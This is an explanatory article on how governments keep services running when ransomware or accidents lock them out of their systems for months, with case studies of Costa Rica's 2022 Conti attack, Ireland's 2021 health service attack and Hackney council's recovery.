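# Government continuity when national digital systems are held hostage for months

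## What does it mean to hold a government's systems hostage?

Governments keep tax accounts, payrolls, medical records and land titles on computers, and many of these services no longer have a working paper version. A lockout is a period in which a government cannot use its own systems or data, whatever the cause. Short lockouts are routine, such as when a server fails and technicians fix it by the afternoon. Serious ones last weeks or months, while paydays, tax deadlines and hospital appointments keep coming.

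The word "hostage" exactly fits one kind of lockout, the kind caused by ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts data, making it unreadable without a decryption key, so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The government still owns the machines and the files are still on them, but only the attackers can make the files readable. *Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of publicly reported incidents from 2019 to 2023 in which ransomware accounted for roughly 32% of cyber events and 38% of the losses.

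Ransomware is an organised trade. The gang behind Conti, the ransomware that struck Costa Rica's government in 2022, kept a core team to manage the software and recruited affiliates to break into networks and deploy it. Such a gang has usually attacked many other victims before it reaches a ministry, whose staff may never have dealt with an attack.

### From entry to demand

An attack starts with a single foothold, which the intruder may get from a stolen password, a deceptive email, an unpatched software flaw, or a supplier whose product the victim trusts. Little visible happens at this stage. Flowerday and colleagues call the network "exposed", the epidemiological term for people who are infected but not yet infectious. In the cases they compare, the exposed period ran from hours or days in the WannaCry outbreak of 2017 to months in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which reached its victims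 through a supplier's software. It lasted days to weeks in the 2023 attacks on the casino companies MGM and Caesars, where the intruders tricked staff into giving them access.

The intruder then spreads, and the most valuable route is the identity system, the central directory that decides who may log in to which computers and services. Someone who controls an administrator's account in that directory can open most of the network without breaking into anything else, and the activity resembles ordinary maintenance. Flowerday and colleagues model the spread as an epidemic, in which the intrusion grows as long as each compromised machine leads, on average, to more than one other. A few hubs, such as the identity system and the tools that install software across a network, can largely determine how far the intrusion spreads. If a government runs many agencies from one directory, losing control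 of that directory therefore exposes them all.

Attackers typically stay hidden for a long time while they find and copy data of interest, and only then deploy the ransomware that locks the systems, according to SecurityWeek, a trade publication. They can then also threaten to publish the stolen data. Even if a government can restore every medical record from its own copies, it cannot make a published record private again.

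Attackers delete or encrypt every backup they can reach from inside the network, because a victim with a good backup has much less reason to pay the ransom. Some ransomware also erases the snapshots of earlier file versions that Windows keeps automatically.

Attackers encrypt systems late in the attack, although encryption is the first thing most employees notice. They then leave a ransom note offering the decryption key for a price. If they have stolen data, they also promise to keep it private, but the victim cannot check whether they do. Gangs have also sold access to the networks of victims who refused to pay.

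Part of the outage results from the victim's own decision to disconnect systems. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells victims to isolate affected systems immediately. If several parts of the network appear to be affected, it advises taking the network offline at the switches, the devices that join computers together. This disconnects healthy systems along with infected ones. The healthy systems should stay offline until somebody has checked them, so far more services can stop than the attackers encrypted.

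### Extortion, destruction and accident

When attackers lock a government's systems to extort money, they have some interest in keeping the data recoverable, because victims will stop paying a gang whose keys never work. A usable key therefore probably exists, and the government has to decide whether to buy it.

An attacker who destroys data instead of locking it removes that choice. Malicious software that does this is called a wiper. The best-known example is NotPetya, which spread in June 2017 through a tampered software update. It displayed a ransom demand, but Flowerday and colleagues note that it lacked a workable way to decrypt files even for victims who paid. Estimates of the total damage exceed $10 billion, and the shipping company Maersk reported losses of roughly $250–300 million. After such an attack, a government can recover only the data it copied beforehand or can rebuild from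 other records.

Officials may not know on the first day which of the two they face, and one attack can involve both. Romania's government said the July 2026 ransomware attack on its land registry had left part of the agency's infrastructure encrypted and deleted, according to Romania Insider's *Romania confirms ransomware attack on cadastre agency, no timeline for full recovery* (2026).

The third cause is an accident, such as a fire, a flood, a failed power supply or a botched update. When a South Korean data centre burned in 2025, the public lost services in much the same way as it would have in an attack. A clerk who has to register a death without a computer faces the same task whatever caused the failure, so a fallback that worked after a fire will probably work after an attack. Accidents also help to explain slow recovery. After a fire there is no intruder to hunt for, so if a government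 needs weeks to restore services, the delay must have other causes, such as missing copies, scarce equipment or poor knowledge of which systems depend on which.

Backups are harder to trust after an intrusion than after a fire. After a fire, last night's copy is sound unless the fire reached it. Chiu (2026) points out in *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* that after an intrusion, responders may not know when the attacker first entered, which passwords were stolen or whether the attacker reached the backups before the encryption began. Reconnecting restored machines may also reinfect clean ones. Chiu writes about factories, but a ministry faces the same uncertainties and has to resolve them before it can safely restore anything.

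Distance also gives less protection against an intruder than against a fire. A second data centre in another city is safe from a fire in the first, but an intruder travels along network connections, so the second centre is only as safe as the accounts and links it shares with the first. A fire can be worse in one respect, because it may destroy the hardware needed to restore the data, which ransomware generally leaves intact. Accidents are therefore a fair guide to how the public copes, but not to how long a government needs before it can trust its own machines.

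### One tax office, hit at noon

Recovery terms are easiest to follow through one invented example. A tax office copies its data every day at midnight. At noon on a Wednesday, ransomware encrypts its systems.

If the midnight copy survives an attack at noon, the office loses every return and payment it recorded in the twelve hours between. If the attack had come just before midnight, it would have lost almost a full day of records. The recovery point objective is the longest period of recent data that an organisation accepts losing. An office that copies its data nightly cannot realistically set this below 24 hours, and to limit the loss to one hour, it would have to copy hourly.

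The midnight copy may not survive, because it sits on a server that the intruder can reach. An offline backup is a copy of data that no one can reach or alter from the network it protects, such as a disk that an employee unplugs and locks in a cupboard. If the office makes one at the end of each Sunday, it loses sixty hours of data instead of twelve, but it still has a tax register. Much of the planning for ransomware is about this trade-off, because the copy that is safest from an intruder is often older than the one that is easiest to restore.

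The recovery time objective is the longest a service is meant to be down before it is restored. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), from the US standards agency NIST, derives it from the total disruption an organisation can tolerate. If the tax office can manage for three days without up-to-date accounts, and needs one of those days to process the backlog, its systems must return within two days. Shorter objectives cost more. NIST contrasts cheap, slow recovery from tape with the much greater expense of a mirrored system, a duplicate that receives every change as it happens. The objective is a target, and setting it doesn't show that the office can meet it.

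To meet a short objective, the office might pay for a disaster recovery site, a second location with equipment and data ready to take over a failed system. How ready varies a good deal. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive*, which sets continuity rules for US federal agencies, distinguishes three levels:

- a hot site runs around the clock and can take over immediately;
- a warm site has the essential equipment and must be working within 12 hours;
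- a cold site has the basic infrastructure but no staff, and its systems stay off until people arrive to start them.

For the most critical systems, NIST's guide suggests a hot site together with mirrored data. This works very well against a fire, because the office might lose only seconds of work. But the mirror can fail completely against ransomware, because it promptly copies the newly encrypted files over the good ones. The office also needs older copies that the intruder can't reach.

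A fallback is a substitute way of delivering a service during an outage, such as paper, telephone or a temporary online form. Taxpayers keep arriving during the outage, so the tax office hands out paper returns and stamps a receipt on each. NIST regards such manual work as typically acceptable only for short disruptions. Longer outages create larger backlogs. If the outage lasts twenty working days and the office accepts 500 paper returns a day, it has 10,000 of them when the computers are restored. Staff must then do reconciliation, which means entering and checking the work done by fallback during the outage. If they can enter 250 old returns a day on top of their normal work, reconciliation takes forty working days, twice as long as the outage. The office must also reconstruct its records from Wednesday morning, for which it may have no paper and may need to ask taxpayers for their own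 records.

### Who governs, and whether services run

National emergency planning long predates ransomware and separates two problems. Continuity of government usually concerns who holds authority, including who becomes president if the president dies and where a parliament meets if its building is gone. Continuity of operations concerns whether services keep running. In the United States the two are linked, and Petersen's *Continuity of Operations (COOP) in the Executive Branch* describes their joint purpose as the survival of constitutional government and of essential federal functions.

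American official usage differs slightly from the everyday distinction. FEMA defines continuity of government as a coordinated effort within a branch of government to keep national essential functions going in a catastrophic emergency. It puts orderly succession under a third heading, "enduring constitutional government". The everyday distinction is more useful for lockouts, because a lockout usually leaves authority intact. Ministers remain in office and their orders remain lawful, but the treasury cannot look up whom it owes.

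The field of continuity of operations should therefore supply the answers, but its standard assumptions fit a long lockout badly. Under the American rules that NIST summarises, an agency must be able to resume its essential functions at another site within 12 hours and sustain them there for up to 30 days. These rules are designed for an agency that has lost a building and can work normally elsewhere. A ransomware attack leaves the building usable, and moving the staff achieves little if the data and the identity system are unusable everywhere. A lockout can also last longer than 30 days. Planners who expect this try to agree beforehand on a minimum viable state, the short list of public functions that must keep working in any crisis.

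### The national cases

Governments restore services in stages, so any single figure for the length of an outage is a simplification, and the lengths below are approximate. Romania's land registry lost its main application on 14 July 2026 (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s real estate market still reeling from major cyberattack*). The application began to restart 28 days later, but only for the agency's staff, its local offices and notaries (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s land registration application e-Terra restarted after ransomware attack*). The agency's other systems were still blocked on 17 August (Zamfir, 2026, *Situația de la Cadastru*).

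| Case | Cause | Start | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, health service | Extortion | May 2021 | About four months to near-full restoration |
| Costa Rica, tax and customs | Extortion | April 2022 | About two months |
| Indonesia, national data centre | Extortion | June 2024 | Days to weeks, depending on the service |
| Ukraine, state registers | Destruction | December 2024 | About one month |
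| Slovakia, land registry | Extortion | January 2025 | Weeks |
| South Korea, national data centre | Accident (fire) | September 2025 | Days to about three months, depending on the system |
| Romania, land registry | Extortion | July 2026 | 28 days for the main application, longer for others |

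## What happened to Costa Rica's government in 2022?

The ransomware gang Conti attacked Costa Rica, a Central American country of about five million people, three weeks before a change of president. On the night of Easter Sunday, 17 April 2022, the gang began encrypting files at the Finance Ministry, which collects taxes, runs customs and pays public employees. The government refused to pay a ransom. The ministry's tax platform returned after 57 days and its customs platform after 68.

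### A stolen password at the Finance Ministry

The intruder had been inside the ministry's network for about a week before anything visibly failed. According to Heimdal Security's *Check out these new details on the Costa Rica government attack*, which summarises a report by the threat-intelligence company AdvIntel, a gang member used stolen credentials to log in through a VPN, the encrypted connection that lets staff reach an office network from outside. AdvIntel says the gang moved into the network on 11 April and stole 672 gigabytes of data on 15 April.

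Jorge Mora, an official at the science and technology ministry (MICITT) who helped lead the early response, gives a compatible account in *Conti's Attack Against Costa Rica Sparks a New Ransomware Era*, a WIRED report reprinted by Q Costa Rica. He says Conti probed the Finance Ministry's systems throughout the week of 10 April and had encrypted files by the early hours of 18 April. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reports that AdvIntel, an outside company, says it learned of the intrusion on 14 April, days before the ministry lost its systems.

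On the morning of 18 April the ministry announced that "technical problems" had disabled ATV, the platform taxpayers use to file and pay, and TICA, which customs officers and traders use for every import and export. Some taxes were due that day, and the ministry postponed the deadline until the first working day after the systems returned. It acknowledged an intrusion only that evening.

The ministry then said it had decided to suspend ATV and TICA so that investigators could examine them, while Mora says the encryption crippled both. Both accounts can be true, since victims usually disconnect more systems than the attackers encrypt, but they leave it unclear how much of the early outage was damage and how much was precaution. Mora recalls in The Record's *Son of Conti* that his team also struggled to understand the real impact, and that the ministry said it had the attack under control when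 it clearly did not.

### From one ministry to 27 institutions

On 18 April a user called "unc1756", the name used in Conti's posts claiming the attack, offered $500 or more on a Russian-language crime forum for access to more Costa Rican networks like the Finance Ministry's. According to a timeline Mora gave WIRED, Conti tried to breach a public body almost every day until 2 May.

On 19 April the gang defaced a MICITT web page and took emails from the National Meteorological Institute. Two days later it stole emails and data on pensions and welfare payments from the Labour Ministry and the family allowances fund. On 23 April it encrypted accounting and personnel files at Cartago's municipal electricity company. The damage the government reported there was to these office records, although The Record's *Costa Rica’s new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack*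 (2022) says a town's energy supplier was brought down. Other targets, including the Justice Ministry and the Rural Development Institute, repelled the attempts.

Rodrigo Chaves, the new president, said on 16 May that the attackers had hit 27 institutions and that nine of them were "very affected". The figure of 27 is the one most often quoted for the whole campaign. It is best read as a count of targets, probably including institutions that lost only a web page or some email as well as those that lost their main systems. The count stayed at 27 after a second gang, Hive, attacked the public health system on 31 May, probably because it already included the social security fund that runs the hospitals. Intruders had reached the fund's human resources site in April.

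Costa Rica has more than 300 public institutions, according to Mario Robles, whose security company worked on the response. Conti attacked fewer than one in ten of them and seriously harmed nine. An analyst at the security company Emsisoft told WIRED that the gang had held an entire government to ransom. That overstates the number of institutions affected, but the nine included the Finance Ministry, through which the rest of the state receives and spends its money. According to The Record, the ministry could not operate any of its digital services, and the signatures and stamps that the law requires on official paperwork became nearly impossible to process. Customs switched to paper, and the state paid its employees from old payroll files.

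### Ten million dollars, then twenty

Conti demanded $10 million on 19 April. The government at first denied having received a ransom request, then said it would not pay. On 21 April the gang offered a 35% discount for prompt payment. President Carlos Alvarado, with less than three weeks left in office, replied that the state would pay nothing and that the attackers wanted to threaten the country's stability during the transition.

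In mid-May the gang doubled its ransom demand to $20 million. Maundrill (2022), in *IOTW*, reported that it also claimed to have insiders in the government and threatened to delete the decryption key within a week. In other posts, the gang urged Costa Ricans to hold rallies and said it was "determined to overthrow the government by means of a cyber attack". Chaves also said that people inside the country were helping Conti, but KrebsOnSecurity notes that he offered no evidence.

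By then, paying the ransom would have achieved much less than in April. Conti had published most of the 672 gigabytes by 8 May, according to The Record, and Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, put the published share at almost 97% in *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022), dated 13 May. (KrebsOnSecurity dates the leak to 20 May, when the gang posted another message.) A payment after mid-May could not have kept the data private, and at most would have secured the decryption key.

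It is also doubtful whether Conti would have delivered one. AdvIntel argues from the gang's internal messages that the attack was not meant to earn a ransom. After Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, victims' advisers warned that paying it might breach American sanctions. The gang's leaders were therefore closing the brand and moving to other gangs, and in AdvIntel's view they attacked Costa Rica to look active in the meantime. The person posting as unc1756 claimed instead that only two people had carried out the attack, and that they did it for money.

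The discount in April suggests that Conti wanted to be paid. The calls for an uprising fit AdvIntel's account better, because they made payment politically harder. Outsiders cannot check the private messages AdvIntel relies on. For a government deciding whether to pay, the more important evidence is AdvIntel's report on 19 May that Conti's negotiation site was down, because a government that changed its mind that week might have found nobody to pay.

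### What Conti claimed, and what others confirmed

Soon after the attack, Conti claimed that it had reached more than 800 Finance Ministry servers and downloaded over 900 gigabytes of databases and over 100 gigabytes of internal documents. It said that it had also encrypted the backups, and that the ministry would probably be unable to restore 70% of its infrastructure. These claims are still repeated as facts, although they came from a gang that was trying to convince its victim to pay.

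The claim that Conti stole data is the best supported, because the gang published about two-thirds of what it said it had. The ministry at first confirmed only that some historical customs data had been exposed. At the end of April, the finance minister, Elian Villegas, told Reuters that the breached customs platforms held sensitive historical information about taxpayers. In May, the ministry was still unsure what the gang had taken.

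The figure of 800 servers has some independent support. Robles estimated that the attack had affected more than 800 servers and "several terabytes" of data at the ministry. He was close to the response, but he would not name the organisations his company had worked for, and the ministry did not answer WIRED's questions. The two figures may also measure different things, because an intruder can reach a server without damaging it.

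The claims about the backups and the 70% come only from Conti. Both main platforms came back without a ransom payment, so the ministry either had usable copies of the essential data or rebuilt it. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Conti's forecast, but it does not prove that the backups survived intact, because a two-month outage would also be expected if staff had to reconstruct much of the data by hand.

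### A new president and an emergency decree

Chaves took office on 8 May, three weeks into the outage, and declared a national emergency the same day. WIRED calls it the first by any country in response to a cyberattack. He had announced the plan on 22 April, and on 3 May associations of manufacturers, hauliers, shippers and customs agents had asked for an emergency declaration because containers were piling up.

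Mora, who had left his post the day before, thought the declaration was unnecessary. The previous government had worried about the signal a declaration would send abroad, and was already coordinating with foreign governments and private companies without one.

The decree's practical effect was mostly financial, although its title covers the entire public sector. Its fourth article, which MICITT quotes in a later decree, authorised ministries, municipalities, state companies and other public bodies to give money to the National Emergency Fund and to help the Presidency cover the costs of the emergency. The decree also let institutions hire faster. The Health Ministry, for instance, used it to contract cybersecurity specialists through the National Emergency Commission, which normally manages floods and earthquakes. At the end of May, a local security consultant told KrebsOnSecurity that other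 organisations were trying to use the declaration to pay for new equipment and better backups. The decree could not fix the shortage of trained people or recover the encrypted files.

By law the Commission coordinates declared emergencies, but this decree put the Presidency in charge. The Commission was also getting a new president, whose appointment appeared in the official gazette on 30 May, according to the digest of the Procuraduría General de la República (2022), the state's legal office. Several bodies handled the daily work. In the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica, breve reseña sobre el incidente, tratamiento y respuesta*, Costa Rican officials describe a permanent situation room for senior figures from the ministries, including MICITT and the intelligence directorate. Working groups included the affected institutions, the judicial police, prosecutors and business associations.

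Much of this arrangement was improvised. On 6 May, nineteen days after the encryption began, officials were still drafting a national protocol, later published by MICITT (2023), setting out which public and private bodies were responsible for what in a cyberattack. On 21 April, Alvarado's government had issued a directive instructing the central ministries to follow MICITT's security recommendations, but it could only urge the autonomous institutions to do so, including the social security fund that runs the hospitals.

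### What foreign governments and Microsoft supplied

The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft all helped in different ways. Mora says the United States, Spain and private companies supplied software and technical indicators, the traces that let defenders recognise Conti's tools on a network. "That blocked Conti a lot," he told WIRED. If he is right, foreign help mattered most at the institutions Conti had not yet broken into.

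Spain's contribution is the best documented. Its National Cryptologic Centre shared expertise and donated licences for microCLAUDIA, a program that analyses ransomware samples and "vaccinates" computers against them. Such a program can stop a known strain from running, but it cannot decrypt files. When Hive struck on 31 May, only 13 of the social security fund's more than 40,000 terminals had it installed, according to Q Costa Rica's *Caja declares an institutional state of emergency due to hacks*. This may be partly because MICITT could not give the fund orders.

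Israel's role is less clear. The Costa Rican officials name it alongside Spain and the United States under a general heading of assistance, analysis and detection. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, also lists Microsoft among those who gave technical assistance in restoring services. The attacked servers ran Microsoft software.

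On 6 May, the United States offered up to $10 million for information identifying Conti's leaders and up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of anyone who took part in its attacks. *Conti abandons all pretense at professionalism* (2022) quotes the notice, which mentioned the damage to Costa Rica's customs and tax platforms. Costa Rican authorities also opened criminal investigations to find possible accomplices in the country. None of this could speed up the recovery. AdvIntel reported that Conti's leaders and main affiliates were already dispersing to other gangs, including Hive. An international police operation shut Hive down in January 2023.

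### Day 57 and day 68

| Date in 2022 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | 0 | Conti begins encrypting files at the Finance Ministry |
| 8 May | 21 | Chaves takes office and declares an emergency |
| 31 May | 44 | Hive attacks the public health system |
| 13 June | 57 | The tax platform, ATV, returns |
| 24 June | 68 | The customs platform, TICA, returns |

The ministry announced on Saturday 11 June that taxpayers could use ATV again from Monday 13 June. EY's *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System* (2022), a notice the accountancy firm sent to its clients, gives the date for customs. Exonet, which handles applications for tax exemptions, came back on the same day as TICA.

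People could log in again on these dates, but work remained. According to EY's notice, traders submitting declarations had to follow the customs authority's rules for moving from the temporary system back to TICA.

The tax platform returned 36 days after the decree, but this timing doesn't show that the decree shortened the outage. The change of government may equally have prolonged the outage, since it removed Mora in the middle of the response. Robles gives a more ordinary explanation for the slow progress. He saw institutions running outdated software that made their services much harder to restore, and some had nobody working on cybersecurity.

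### Audits before and since

Costa Rica's institutions had been warned before the 2022 attack. In June 2020 the Contraloría General de la República (2020), the national audit office, described digital risks that could interrupt public services during the pandemic. Internal auditors at the national housing institute (INVU) had asked for a continuity plan in October 2017. INVU's *Informe de Seguridad de Información* (2021) shows that the institute was still budgeting for one four years later, and that its last internal and external penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, were in 2013. Mora says he and his colleagues told the government such an attack was likely and that "they didn't listen". Robles counted fewer than five people overseeing security controls across the 300 or more institutions.

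MICITT measured the problem while the recovery was under way. It examined 226 institutions and published the results in late June 2022, as Q Costa Rica's *Most institutions in Costa Rica do not have cybersecurity personnel* reports:

- 188 had no specialised cybersecurity staff;
- 99 had not introduced two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password;
- 88 used operating systems that their makers no longer supported;
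- 51 had no backup policy;
- 86 did not test whether they could restore their backups.

The login figure is directly relevant to how Conti got in, because a stolen password alone is usually not enough to enter a network that requires a second proof of identity. The last figure matters more for recovery, because it means that more than a third of the institutions could not know whether their backups worked.

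A year after the emergency decree, auditors found that the Health Ministry, which regulates the health sector and is separate from the social security fund, had still not done the basic planning. The ministry relied on at least 15 systems for its main work, including those for organ donation and disease surveillance. The Contraloría General de la República's *Informe de auditoría de carácter especial sobre la seguridad de la información* (2023) reports that the ministry had not identified which of its systems were critical or decided what to restore first. It also had not defined how long an outage it could tolerate, how to test its backups or how to recover from an incident. The ministry had issued new security rules after an attack of its own in September 2022, but these improved its defences without filling those gaps.

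National reforms have also favoured defence. In March 2023 the United States offered $25 million, mainly for a security operations centre, where analysts watch government networks for signs of attack. The centre might well catch the next intruder during the week before encryption, when nobody stopped Conti. In November 2023 the government presented a national cybersecurity strategy for 2023–2027. MICITT's rules for distributing the American aid are based on a technical report from March 2024, almost two years after the attack.

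Before the attack, in November 2020, the legislature had approved a $157 million World Bank loan to replace the Finance Ministry's tax, customs and financial systems over six years. By December 2024 the ministry had completed 23.6% of the work, against a planned 68.7%, according to the Contraloría General de la República's *Gestión de proyectos en Hacienda Digital* (2025). The audit attributes the delay to fragmented management. It also found that the ministry did not contract for the main replacement systems until three years after the loan's approval, and that it diverted part of the loan to recovering from the 2022 attack.

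## Why does recovery take months, and does a decryption key shorten it?

Costa Rica refused to pay Conti and needed 57 days to restore its tax platform. A year earlier, the same gang's ransomware had struck Ireland's public health service. The service had a working decryption key within seven days, without paying, but still took more than four months to restore nearly everything. Its recovery therefore helps show which steps a key can speed up.

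The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. In 2021 it had about 350 IT staff for more than 4,500 servers, 70,000 computers and other devices, and over 1,000 applications. The fullest account of that year's cyberattack is PwC's review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which the HSE's board commissioned.

### Fifty-seven days of warning

On 18 March 2021 an HSE employee opened a malicious Excel file attached to an email. On 31 March the antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use. Technicians had set the software to record threats without blocking them, and nobody followed up the alert. The intruder then did little until 7 May, when they began using administrators' accounts and reached the HSE's servers. By 12 May they had also broken into seven hospitals.

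Dublin's Beaumont Hospital noticed malicious activity and alerted the HSE on 12 May. HSE staff investigated and wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source of the threat. The Department of Health received its own alert on 13 May, called in specialists and installed a security tool that stopped the ransomware on most of its systems. The HSE did nothing comparable, and the gang started the encryption at about 1 a.m. on 14 May, 57 days after the first infection.

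*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, compares these times with IBM's averages for 550 organisations that suffered data breaches. The average victim took 207 days to discover a breach and 70 to contain it, while the HSE took 57 and 130. The HSE discovered its breach sooner largely because the attackers revealed themselves by encrypting its files, and few of the organisations in IBM's sample are likely to have had to restore a whole national health service.

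### Isolating the network and tracing the intruder

Isolation is the quickest step. Hospitals began reporting failures at 02:50, technicians found encrypted servers at 04:36, and by 10:00 the HSE had switched off all its systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet.

The HSE had to switch off everything because its network was "flat", meaning it had few internal barriers. This made it easy for staff to reach the applications they needed, but also for an intruder to move around. PwC concluded that the HSE had no realistic way to isolate only the infected parts. As a result, even hospitals whose own computers were sound lost the national systems. One hospital hired an outside firm to check its systems and was providing critical radiotherapy again within the first week, but the HSE had no agreed rule about who could make such decisions locally.

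Responders then have to trace the intruder before they can trust any backup or password. The HSE could not do this with its own tools because it did not collect activity records centrally, and the ransomware had irrecoverably encrypted the server that held its antivirus alerts. Mandiant, a security company that the HSE hired on the day of the attack, had to install its own monitoring software first.

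Mandiant eventually traced the intrusion to the Excel file. It found that the intruder had compromised 180 systems and at least 26 accounts with administrator rights over a whole domain, a group of computers that share one directory. It also found encrypted files on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. The true numbers were probably higher, because staff had restored or rebuilt some machines before Mandiant could examine them. Any recovery involves this conflict between investigation and repair, since wiping a machine to get it working also erases the evidence on it.

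### The identity system, then the backups

Responders rebuild the identity system early because both servers and staff need it to log in. To shut the intruder out of it, they have to replace administrators' passwords, remove accounts they cannot explain and check who has gained new privileges.

The HSE recovered its main identity system within days, but its applications took months. The identity system was the only part of a large ransomware recovery for which the HSE had recovery plans in writing. Those plans may explain the difference, although one case cannot prove it.

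Testing backups for hidden access takes longer. The first HSE computer was infected on 18 March, and the intruder reached the servers on 7 May. A server backup from April was therefore probably clean, but it was several weeks out of date. One from 12 May was nearly current but might have contained the intruder's tools. A careful team restores a copy on a separate network, searches it for those tools and replaces its passwords before connecting it to anything. The team has to do this for each system and may have to start again with an older copy.

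The ransomware had encrypted some of the HSE's online backups, and staff had copied data to offline tape only periodically. An internal audit in 2019 had found that the HSE's data centres had no standard approach to backup. The HSE began restoring from backups anyway, and by about 19 May one large hospital had the national medical imaging system back. But the HSE told the state auditor that restoring so many systems, mainly from disks and tapes, would have taken much longer than decrypting them.

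### What happened after the key arrived

On 20 May, six days after the attack, the gang posted a link to a program that would decrypt the files. Mandiant confirmed the next day that it worked, then reverse-engineered it and wrote a more stable version. Technicians, with help from the Irish army and others, had to load this version onto each affected device.

Decryption made files readable but did not remove the intruder's software or change stolen passwords, so a decrypted machine was not yet safe. On 24 May the HSE and Mandiant issued requirements, known as "go to green", that every system had to meet before it could rejoin the network.

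| Time since the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community care applications restored | Business applications restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% | 64% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% | 79% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% | 91% |

The date in the last row may be too early. PwC puts it at three months but cites a briefing of 21 September, which was 130 days after the attack. The state auditor uses the September date for the servers. By then the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

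Even with the key, decrypting the first half of the servers took about a month. After two months, 94% of the servers were readable, but a fifth of the business applications still did not work.

The lag came mostly from dependencies between systems. Before a laboratory can use its system, for example, technicians may have to restore the identity system, a database, a storage server and a link to patients' records. The HSE had no up-to-date list of its applications or their dependencies. Staff had to find out who owned an application, which servers it ran on and sometimes what it was for, and in some cases only the supplier knew. They also had no offline copies of network diagrams.

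The order of work also changed. IT teams started with seven clinical applications from a list drawn up for a European security law. After the responders moved into one building on 21 May, they switched to restoring whole clinical services, with everything each needed. Hospitals that did not use the standard national systems waited longer.

### Staff computers and outside connections

Cleaning staff computers is simple work, but there is a lot of it. The HSE handed out its first clean laptops between 19 and 21 May and began opening drop-in centres for community health workers' devices a few days later. Email reopened to 34,000 users on 28 May, but some found their mailboxes empty. By 21 September staff had reported more than 38,000 email problems, over half of them since 20 July. The email problems also slowed the recovery because the people restoring applications needed email too.

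Reconnecting agencies takes time because their systems have to be checked first. Before a hospital could rejoin the network, Mandiant had to check it for signs of the intruder. If it found any, the hospital had to agree its own recovery plan with Mandiant and the HSE and pass through three "gateways". The first restored the hospital's internal systems without internet access, the second allowed specific internet uses, and the third restored normal access. The last hospital finished on 10 September. On at least one occasion, somebody reconnected a possibly infected system before Mandiant had cleared it.

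This step can be slow even when an attack does little damage. The Department of Health blocked most of the encryption and moved its email to a cloud service within a week. But it did not reconnect to the government's shared office systems until 14 June, a month after the attack, when it had met the requirements of the government's chief information office.

Chiu calls the evidence needed at this point "proof of recovery", a record of where a restored system came from, who can log in to it and what risks remain. Without it, each neighbouring agency must either risk reconnecting or stay disconnected.

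### Why extra staff cannot remove the minimum

Some of this work can be split up, so ten teams can clean laptops nearly ten times as fast as one. Other steps must happen in order. Investigators have to work out roughly when the intruder arrived before anyone can choose a safe backup, staff cannot log in to a rebuilt application while the identity system is down, and a hospital cannot pass its checks until its servers are ready.

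Suppose that a ministry's recovery contains 30 days of steps that must follow one another, and another 60 days of work for a single team that any number of teams could share. With *n* teams, the recovery takes 30 + 60/*n* days:

- one team needs 90 days;
- two teams need 60 days;
- four teams need 45 days;
- ten teams need 36 days.

The first extra team saves a month, while going from four teams to ten saves nine days. The total stays at 30 days or more regardless of how many teams are added.

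In real recoveries, steps overlap. The HSE had one hospital's imaging system working while Mandiant was still investigating. The minimum applies to each service separately, so a few urgent systems can return in weeks while the last ones take months. The formula also assumes that new people can start work at once. At the HSE, a few employees held much of the knowledge of how systems fitted together, so newcomers had to wait for their help. PwC thought this had probably lengthened the recovery. Within five days, managers introduced rotas because they were worried about burnout. Outside specialists are scarce too, particularly if several victims need the same response teams at once.

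### The backlog after the systems return

The last step in recovery is reconciling records made during the outage with the existing ones. In Ireland, many patients received temporary record numbers during the outage, and staff later had to match these to the patients' real files. The HSE reported that it could not retrieve some data. It could not tell the Comptroller and Auditor General how much time staff had spent keeping paper records or entering them afterwards.

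The length of this stage depends mainly on spare capacity. An office that receives 1,000 forms a day and cannot process any for 60 days has 60,000 waiting when its systems return. If staff can then process 1,500 a day, they can keep up with the 1,000 new forms and clear 500 old ones. Clearing the backlog takes 60,000 ÷ 500 = 120 days, so the office is back to normal 180 days after the attack.

Small changes in capacity can greatly change how long the backlog takes to clear. At 2,000 forms a day, the same office would finish in 60 days. At 1,100 it would need 600, and at 1,000 it would never finish. If staff process 1,500 forms a day in the order they arrive, a person who applies on the day the office reopens waits 40 days for an answer.

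Extra workers help far more at this stage than earlier in the recovery, because clerks can usually process their forms independently. A government that sends its temporary staff home when the systems return loses them when they would help most.

### Hackney, five years on

The London borough of Hackney faced a long recovery after attackers using the Pysa ransomware struck its council in October 2020. They encrypted 440,000 files and affected at least 280,000 people, according to *London Borough of Hackney reprimanded following cyber-attack* (2024), a statement from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

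Hackney Citizen's *Cyber attack* (2021) reported that five months after the attack, the council still could not say when normal service would return. The council had already been moving to cloud servers when the attack came, and it decided to restore its systems there rather than rebuild equipment it meant to abandon. It therefore had to carry out an emergency recovery and a major IT project at the same time, which may help explain the delay.

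Staff restored a billing system in time for the council to set its 2021 budget, but people who moved into or within the borough could not register for council tax or update their details until around September 2022. The news article *September 29 2022* (2022) put the number affected at 10,000 to 15,000 and reported the council's estimate that collecting the missing tax could take four years. Social care staff had recovered the core data after a year but still lacked some functions they needed to work normally, according to BreachExchange's *Town Hall ‘still working to recover data’ more than a year after*.

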